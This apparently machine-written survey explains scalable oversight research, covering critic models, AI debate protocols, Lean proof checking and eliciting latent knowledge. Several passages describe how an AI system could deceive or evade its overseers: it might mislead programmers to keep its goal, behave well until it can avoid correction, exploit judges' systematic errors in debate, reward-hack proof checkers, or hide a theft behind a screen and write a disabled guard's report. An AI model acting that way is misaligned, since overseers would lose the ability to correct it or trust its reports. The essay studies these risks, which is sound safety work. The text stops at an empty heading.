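# Separate critic models or the corrected AI itself as the source of knowledge about its flaws

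## Who can tell an overseer what is wrong with work that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that tries to keep human supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided. Developers train language models by having people rate answers and shifting the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This method works only as well as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) names two tasks that exceed this ability, finding every bug in a codebase and finding every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on people's ratings of such work may learn to write things that look right but contain errors people systematically miss. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, may also act faster than anyone can review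 their work or operate outside the reviewer's expertise.

The overseer is the person or institution that decides whether to accept an AI system's work and whether to correct the system. The corrected system is the AI that did the work and that the overseer would change on learning of a flaw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an overseer that has far fewer resources than the system and cannot reproduce the reasoning it has to assess. The overseer must therefore learn of flaws from something that can find them, which may be a critic or the corrected system itself. A critic is a model given the task of stating in words what is wrong with a piece of work. The corrected system can serve as the source if the overseer can get it to report the information it has, and methods for doing this are called elicitation. A judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, then reads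 the work and the criticism and gives a verdict. In debate, the best-known arrangement, two models argue against each other before a judge. These methods are still mostly confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Accepting correction and knowing what to correct

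Older work on correcting AI systems focused instead on the risk that a capable system might resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists" outside correction. An agent that maximises some goal U usually achieves more of U if it keeps that goal, so it has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing U with the goal they meant. The AI systems of 2015 posed no such problem because people could simply stop and change them "when a bug is discovered", but this leaves open who discovers the bug.

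Suppose a system writes control software for a power grid and leaves an error in it that no engineer on the staff can spot. The system lets anyone stop it, retrain it or rewrite its goals, but nobody does because nobody knows about the error. The grid runs on faulty software, just as it would if the system had resisted every correction. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, leaves the same gap in its definition. It calls goals corrigible if they "allow changes requested through designated channels", but somebody must first have a reason to request a change.

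Some writers want AI systems to do more than accept correction. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) asks for systems that help their makers find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made and stay informed about what the AI is doing. In a story from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), the agent would have reported a fault in its own thinking unprompted if it had found one. Arbital's encyclopedia entry, also called *Corrigibility*, is more cautious. Its basic definition forbids the agent to deceive its operators or obscure its thought processes. The entry treats active help as a separate "stronger form", because people might prefer an AI that stays passive while they shut it down. An agent can meet the basic definition and still leave its overseer unaware of a flaw, because the agent may not have noticed the flaw either.

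### What has to hold before the overseer learns of a flaw

The overseer learns of a flaw only if some model has knowledge of it, can put that knowledge into words, and has a reason from its training to do so. The overseer must also be able to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

In this literature, saying that a model "knows" of a flaw means little more than that something in its behaviour or internal processing tracks the flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked models a yes-or-no question about whether an answer contained a flaw, and used Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]) as the score. Researchers who look for such information inside the network call it latent knowledge. A model may also make a mistake that neither it nor any other model can recognise, and no amount of questioning will reveal that mistake.

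Describing a flaw is a separate skill from detecting one. The same models also learned to write critiques. In one example, the passage is a story told by a subject of a quiet king, and its last words reveal that the king is a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, whereas a bare "yes, flawed" would have made the overseer suspicious of the summary without explaining what was wrong. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, a difference called the discriminator-critique gap.

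A model that can detect and describe a flaw may still have no incentive to report it. Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. If raters mark down answers that admit to a doubtful step, the model learns to leave the admission out, and if they reward a critic for every flaw it lists, the critic learns to list many. Soares and colleagues argue that a system that maximises a utility function U, and has learned that its programmers intended a different goal, has an incentive to mislead them about this difference, which they would need to know about to correct the system. Their argument concerns idealised agents that maximise expected utility, and how closely trained language models resemble such agents is an open empirical question.

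Critiques can also be false alarms. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a flaw. They needed a separate yes-or-no task, judging whether a critique was valid and helpful, to sort the real ones from the rest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes critics as imperfect aids because they can "hallucinate problems".

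Critics could plausibly help an overseer because checking a reported flaw often takes less skill than finding it. One of the artificial tasks in the 2022 work, 3-SAT, is an especially clear example. The task supplies a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the model must set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses are true. Finding such an assignment can take an enormous search. To show that a proposed assignment fails, a critic only has to name one false clause, which the judge can confirm by checking the values of its three variables. It is much less clear whether criticism of a research plan or a legal argument can ever be broken down into checks this small.

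### Where the flaw shows

Anyone who can read the formula can see the failed clause. A bug in a program is also visible to a reader who has the code and knows what the program should do. Finding flaws that are visible in the work itself depends only on ability, so a critic as able as the corrected system can in principle find them without its help.

Other flaws are visible only to someone who has the same facts as the author of the work. Suppose an AI system runs forty experiments and writes a paper about the one with the best test score. Every number in the paper may be correct. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a check for this kind of selective reporting, in which the auditor receives the finished paper, every configuration the system tried and the logs of those runs. Once an overseer has the logs, any competent reader can see the selection. Facts that appear in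 no log are harder to get. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from its ability to learn facts about the universe that people have not learned. A critic that lacks such a fact cannot see that the work conflicts with it, however well the critic reasons.

A flaw can also lie in how or why a system did the work, even when the product looks fine. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillator. One of the solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The circuit gave the required output, but it would have had no signals to pick up away from those computers. Motives are even harder to see. Soares and colleagues also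 describe an agent that pursues its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its work may be as good as an honest system's, and in that case a critic that reads only the work would have no flaw to find.

### When a machine can do the checking

In formal mathematics, a mechanical checker can replace the critic. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of Leslie Valiant's that had been open since the late 1970s.

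The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, which are sums of the same products of matrix entries, except that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of an n × n matrix. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) such operations for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that these certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Because Lean rejects a proof with a gap, an overseer who cannot follow any of the argument can still rely on it. No model has to notice an error, describe it or have a reason to report it.

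Mathematicians used to depend on critics to find errors in proofs. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Anthropic tells this story in its announcement that its model Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the same theorem in 11 days.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another replaces "there is a point at least as high as every other" with "for every point there is one at least as high". The replacement is trivially true, since each point is as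 high as itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

Such slips are common. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them repeats across copies of the same collection. For 398 of the warnings, a machine could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or showing that nothing could satisfy its assumptions. The checking software can fail as well. A bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 let one command report success although the kernel had not verified the theorem in the ordinary way, and at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers that learn from reward to exploit any such loophole, which would be reward hacking,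 or getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

So people still read the statement. When an AI system from the company Harmonic produced a Lean proof for one of Paul Erdős's problems, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the formal statement was correct (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat). Anthropic confirmed with a comparison program that Claude's statement of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Lean's main community library. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that once the statement is settled, people can spend the effort they save on judging whether the result matters. But much of the work that AI systems do has no formal statement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks of interest have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, and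 these require human judgment.

### How far the critic stands from the system it checks

An overseer can choose a critic that is more or less closely related to the system being corrected. The closest critic is the system itself, reviewing its work in the same conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that this review is biased towards confirming the first output, because that output anchors everything that follows. It proposes giving only the work to the same model in a new conversation, without revealing that the model wrote it. Withholding this may matter, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

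A system that reviews its own work is doing self-critique, even in a fresh conversation. A separate critic differs from the corrected system in its weights or training, not only in its prompt. The two may share a base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, and have been trained differently since. The critic may also be another developer's model.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and they expected the critic to know about any mistake the writer "knows about". We can't expect the same of a critic from another developer. Such a critic may not share the corrected system's blind spots or whatever reasons that system has for not reporting its mistakes. But it may be less independent than its different origin suggests, because models from different companies can accept the same false claim. Neither then objects,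 and the overseer sees what looks like sound work.

### Three answers

People disagree about whether an overseer should learn about an AI system's flaws from separate critics or from the system itself. Some argue that separate critics are enough, as long as they are about as capable as the system they check and a judge can use what they say. Others argue that some of the knowledge exists only in the corrected system, especially knowledge of how and why it acted as it did, so the overseer has to get it from there. A third group doubts that the choice resolves much, because a critic is also a model whose knowledge someone has to draw out.

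## The case for relying on separate critics and debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, first set out debate as a way to supervise AI systems. The paper starts with tasks that people can already supervise. For some, people can show a model what to do, as when they label photographs and the model learns to imitate the labels. For others, they can only judge the result. Few people could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On harder tasks, a critic could point out flaws that people miss, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might any criticism of that criticism. Debate continues this exchange, with two systems answering each other until a person can see which is right.

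Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year, recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate a system's work with the help of assistants trained the same way on easier tasks. The OpenAI team that trained critique models in 2022 used a single round of criticism. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces both debate and recursive reward modelling to the idea that people can use improving AI systems to strengthen their own judgement. None of these researchers claimed that criticism alone makes AI safe, and Irving and colleagues expected developers to need other methods as well.

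### Why an opponent might be enough

The case rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The critic has to show only one part that fails, just as a single unsatisfied clause refutes a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system responds by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to a library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can check the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

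Debate also gives the reviewer a reason to point out mistakes, because it is a zero-sum game and neither side benefits from hiding the other's. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but decided against it because the two could then agree on the same lie. Opposed rewards may not be stable in training, however. Once both debaters have learned honesty, they may lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and one of them can then go back to lying and win for a while.

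An opponent must also be capable enough to notice what the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same network for both debaters so that they are equally strong. The opponent then shares all its weights with the model it criticizes, and only their rewards differ. Opposed rewards may stop the opponent from covering up a mistake it knows about, but they do not help when both copies believe the mistake is correct.

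Finally, the judge reads only what the debaters write, so nobody has to interpret a network's internals. Debate also doesn't restrict how developers build their models, which matters if safe methods are to compete with unsafe ones. Irving and colleagues suggested optionally letting each debater see the other's internal activations. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The opponent would learn of the lie but would still have to convince the judge.

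### How the game works

The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Training then makes both debaters more likely to argue in ways that win.

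In the 2018 paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement. This does no harm if the debate continues until neither debater can change the judge's mind again. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning an answer counts as losing.

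The debaters follow one line of argument about Alaska and Bali, each choosing the reply that most weakens the other's case, rather than listing everything that matters. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree. A novice who could not judge any of the moves can still count the final score.

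The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater may also admit ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. After training, users can take the first answer and skip the debate. A small experiment with images of handwritten digits gave some early support. A classifier that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying program took turns choosing them.

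### What a limited judge can decide

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. The class P contains the questions that such a program can answer alone. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof short enough for the program to check, even if finding the proof is far beyond it. A judge who reads one argument from one AI system can therefore settle questions in NP. Each further statement extends the judge's reach:

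| Statements the judge reads | The answer to question q is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, from Alice | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two, from Alice and then Bob | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can say | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists generally expect it to be much larger. The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

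Counting prime numbers shows how the debaters manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. She says four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half. Alice now claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the first of these ranges, where 11 is the only prime. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 9 is prime. The judge has only had to add some small numbers and check whether 9 is prime. For all the numbers below 2^100, a range that nobody could search, the same debate takes 100 splits.

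Bob's part is much harder than the judge's, because at every split he has to know which half contains the false count. He can know this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the result suggests that a judge can supervise work beyond the judge's own abilities if the debaters are good enough.

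The same paper lists cases where this may fail. In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference about mathematical objects that the judge has never heard of. The judge could perhaps check the form of the inference without understanding the terms, but whether people do this reliably is an empirical question. Debate also can't settle some facts, such as how a coin landed when neither side can show the coin to the judge. And when Alice reports the result of a random process, such as a noisy simulation, she can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is wildly improbable, which leaves Bob no false step to point to.

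### When neither debater can find the error

The assumption of unlimited computing power soon caused problems in experiments with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Changing the rules prevented several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words, Barnes and Christiano allowed cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know what was said later in the debate. They found no fix for "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate, even though both knew that the conclusion was false.

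Suppose a debater defends a faulty bridge design with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step is plausible and necessary to the conclusion, but one is false. The opponent is confident from experience with similar bridges that the design is unsafe, but neither debater knows which step is false, and checking any step requires an expensive test. The judge can afford only one test and picks a step at random, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the error. Otherwise the step passes, just as it would if all 1,000 steps were true. Even a judge who tested 500 different steps would miss the error half the time. The opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

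Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if it is not. The debater can then support each assertion with two more in a similar way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions at the bottom, and still exactly one of them is false.

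An honest argument that an expert has to spell out for a layperson is often long and collapses if a single step fails, just like an obfuscated one. A judge therefore can't reliably use these features to tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments about their physics problems, and each had about 30 steps before it was half complete.

They concluded that the original hope was too optimistic. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This is a close relative of NP, in which one side writes out a complete proof and the checker may use random numbers to verify it. Debate can then still help with an argument too long for a person to read, but not with one too long for the debaters to search. Some knowledge may have no usable argument behind it, because a model picked it up from patterns in data. This gap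 is one motive for trying to get knowledge from the system directly.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response to the problem is to restrict debate to arguments that the honest side can check in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. They model human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers one yes-or-no question at a time, and count how many questions the judge must ask it.

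The protocol has three stages, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and a large literature requires many such decisions. Alice first carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of what an expert would say about each study. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong. Finally, the judge examines only that step and decides for Bob if it is wrong and for Alice if it is right.

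The number of human judgements stays constant however long Alice's record is. Obfuscation does not work here because Bob can go through the entire record and predict the human verdict on each step. In the bridge example, this would mean Bob could predict each test result with little effort, which the example rules out. The protocol therefore avoids obfuscation by assuming that the argument consists of steps that people can judge and that the debaters have the resources to process all of them.

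Satisfying that assumption can take a lot of work. A model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that gives an answer in a few steps, while a justification that people could follow might be as long as the data itself. A system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. If Alice saved effort by giving a short argument in her own terms and expanding only the step that Bob challenges, Bob would have to choose among steps that he may be unable to check, and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

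### Estimating where the error might be

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob, the estimator, an easier task than finding the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she named the right direction. The rules also compare Bob's estimates from one round to the next, so he cannot doubt a conclusion while remaining fully confident in everything that supports it.

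Suppose Alice defends the bridge by repeatedly halving her argument until, after ten rounds, one step is left. Bob does not know which step is false, so he spreads his doubt evenly and gives this last step a probability of about 0.999. Alice does not know where the error is either, and she has almost certainly arrived at a true step. She can show that Bob's probability was too low, but only by about 0.001, so her reward is tiny. Bob still gives a low probability to the claim that the bridge is safe.

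Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains from dishonesty close to zero on average, using not too much more computation than she does. The computation he needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims into which Alice divides each claim, so she may use only a few at a time. With ten, the factor would be about a billion. The proof does not give developers a way to build Bob's strategy, because the procedure in it consults the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a false claim on some of them.

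This protection makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can cast doubt on a true argument just as he can on a false one. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of changing. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, however the errors are correlated.

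The bridge argument is far less stable. If each of its 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of being false, exactly one step may always be false, and then the conclusion always fails. Here ρ is 1,000. The stability condition excludes long arguments like this one, whose conclusion depends on every step, even when the argument is sound and both debaters know it. The overseer then loses a correct answer but does not accept a false one. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of a dispute and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

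An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the conditional probabilities of the smaller claims, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the error and redefined stability in terms of each claim's overall probability.

### How much checking debate requires

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler choice. After Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. He doesn't need to know which part is false. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of drug studies are favourable when at most half are. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable, so a random pick from those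 has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one.

Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds, 99 smaller claims in each and ρ equal to 4, this is a 1 in 64 chance, and 300 repetitions would expose a false claim about 99% of the time. A complete search would have to cover 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, neither of which is true of prover-estimator debate.

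The paper also proves that no protocol of this type can do substantially better if the participants can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. To be right about the bridge argument 90% of the time, Bob and the judge would together need verdicts on at least 800 of the 1,000 steps. Bob could predict most of these verdicts instead of asking a person, but he would still have to work out each one. It is still unknown whether another approach could avoid this limit, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what Alice can compute.

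The judge in a debate can have very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and the debate record a judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, a computation built from elementary logical operations. Bob then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. The same technique extends to everything in PSPACE, and the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the debaters in this model again have unlimited power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. In theory, then, debate is limited less by human time than by whether an opponent with realistic resources can find the flaw, or whether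 a false conclusion requires so many flaws that a random search will hit one.

### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These theorems treat the judge's verdict on a small question as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption for a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. With each additional check, the person is more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. If the person has an independent 95% chance of carrying out each check correctly and rejects a claim after one failure, a true claim survives 20 checks only about 36% of the time.

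An overseer can reduce random mistakes by asking several judges. If three judges each err on 10% of questions independently, their majority errs on 2.8%, but if all three err on the same 10%, so does the majority. Debate could make these shared errors worse, because the debaters influence which small question the judge ends up answering. A dishonest debater that has learned which questions judges get wrong can steer the argument toward those questions.

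Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. They argued that once judges are skilled enough, only the debaters' ability would limit debate, but they did not know whether people are that skilled. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of diverse judges as a possible remedy, which would work only to the extent that the jurors' mistakes differ.

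Judges may also do better if they attend to the right kind of evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons that human judges gave for their verdicts and found that those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate. However, the samples were small and the cases varied in difficulty.

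## The case for asking the system itself

Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to let people learn anything that a machine learning model knows. Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the fatal error, made this look unlikely. A year later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took a different approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asking how developers could train a system to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the report, whose title, shortened to ELK, became the usual name for the problem.

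### The SmartVault

Their main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and so much machinery that no person could operate it all, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and say which ones look good. Another model learns to imitate these judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would earn approval.

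People judge only the video, because the more sophisticated plans are too complicated to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. More cameras would help only until the SmartVault found plans that fool all of them. Sending in a guard to check may not help either, because in the worst case the SmartVault could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

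Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must already contain the missing fact. If the screen tears an hour after the theft, a predictor that correctly predicts the tear must have kept track of the screen. To get this information, developers could add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and gives verbal answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An overseer who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

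### Two reporters that earn the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. They might let an AI run the vault that is weak enough for people to follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering. They would reward the reporter for correct answers, then have to hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

This training could produce either of two very different reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe them by assuming that the predictor and the people both model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". One reporter,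 the direct translator, finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and converts it into one of these values. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
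|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a perfect screen | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training includes only safe diamonds and clumsy thefts, so both reporters get every answer right. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't. A critic that compared the human simulator's answers with the video would find nothing to object to.

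### Why honest assistants may not be enough

Better training examples might separate the two. For instance, a person could run the vault, secretly tamper with it and then label the example truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits the ninth, while an observer thinks of three others and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, still gets everything right. It would fail later if the SmartVault used a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory in a way that no person's knowledge of physics could explain.

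People would therefore have to understand more, and AI assistants could help them. Debate and recursive reward modelling are two proposed ways to train such assistants. Christiano and colleagues expect many problems with these methods, but for the sake of argument they assume that developers have solved them all, and that the assistants do research and report the results honestly, as well as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had already studied the obstacles to debate, and thought the most severe difficulties would remain even in this optimistic case.

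The difficulty comes from how the predictor learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains it, adjusts the network little by little in whatever way improves its predictions, and nobody has to understand why an adjustment helps. The assistants have to improve people's understanding, through hypotheses, experiments and explanations that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. The report gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Training a more powerful AlphaFold could plausibly take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

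The expense of training assistants matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without it. Suppose that the predictor cost $100 million to train, and that assistants able to teach people everything it learned would cost $2 billion. A developer with $10 million to spend on oversight gets assistants that can teach only part of it. People use these assistants to label the training examples, and the labels are correct as far as anyone can tell. The reporter can then get a perfect score as a human simulator, by predicting what people with these assistants would believe. If the SmartVault later hides a theft in a way that only its predictor has learned about, people using the assistants will still believe that the diamond is safe, and the reporter will give the same answer.

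The assistants here are honest and reason well, but they lack some knowledge that the predictor has. The overseer does not need all of it. The discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, includes the example of a robber who uses complicated new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera. Explaining the technology might exceed the computing budget, but anyone can understand that the diamond is gone.

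Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. They call this narrow elicitation. The system may attribute anything else to chance. These questions are about the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do, so the SmartVault example does not directly support the claim that overseers must ask a system about its motives. The same techniques might still help with motives, because in both cases training has to favour an honest model over another that scores equally well.

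### Knowledge without a short argument

A debater that did know about the theft might still be unable to prove it to a judge. In an online exchange with Christiano, the AI researcher Alex Ray suggested that ELK was not about obfuscated knowledge, since there is a plain fact that would change people's minds if they knew it. Christiano disagreed, arguing that the predictor's network may work "just because", meaning that it predicts well and there is no simpler reason to trust it. To convince the judge, the debater would have to show that the network describes reality well and that it implies the theft happened.

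Christiano explained the problem in terms of complexity. A person's verdict may depend on a small piece of an exponentially large computation. The person could read the piece, but no proof of manageable length shows that it is the right one, and other equally small pieces would lead to a different verdict. In the SmartVault, the piece might be a record of what stands on the pedestal at noon. One debater shows the judge a record with a diamond, and the other shows a record without one. Both records are short and clear, but the judge cannot tell which is genuine without repeating the whole computation. With a real network, developers could read any number in it, but the debaters could still disagree about which numbers represent the pedestal.

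Elicitation, as Christiano described it to Ray, doesn't require the proof. People ask for a particular piece, and the system reports what that piece actually was instead of inventing one. The overseer has no argument to check, so they have to trust the training that produced the answer. It therefore matters a great deal whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator.

Ray would rather avoid the problem by building systems that people can understand at every stage of their development. He accepts that this would be a large handicap, since such a system could use only reasoning that people can follow. A commenter objected that any useful model of the world must be huge and complicated because the world is, but Ray thinks compact models are possible.

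### How far the argument reaches

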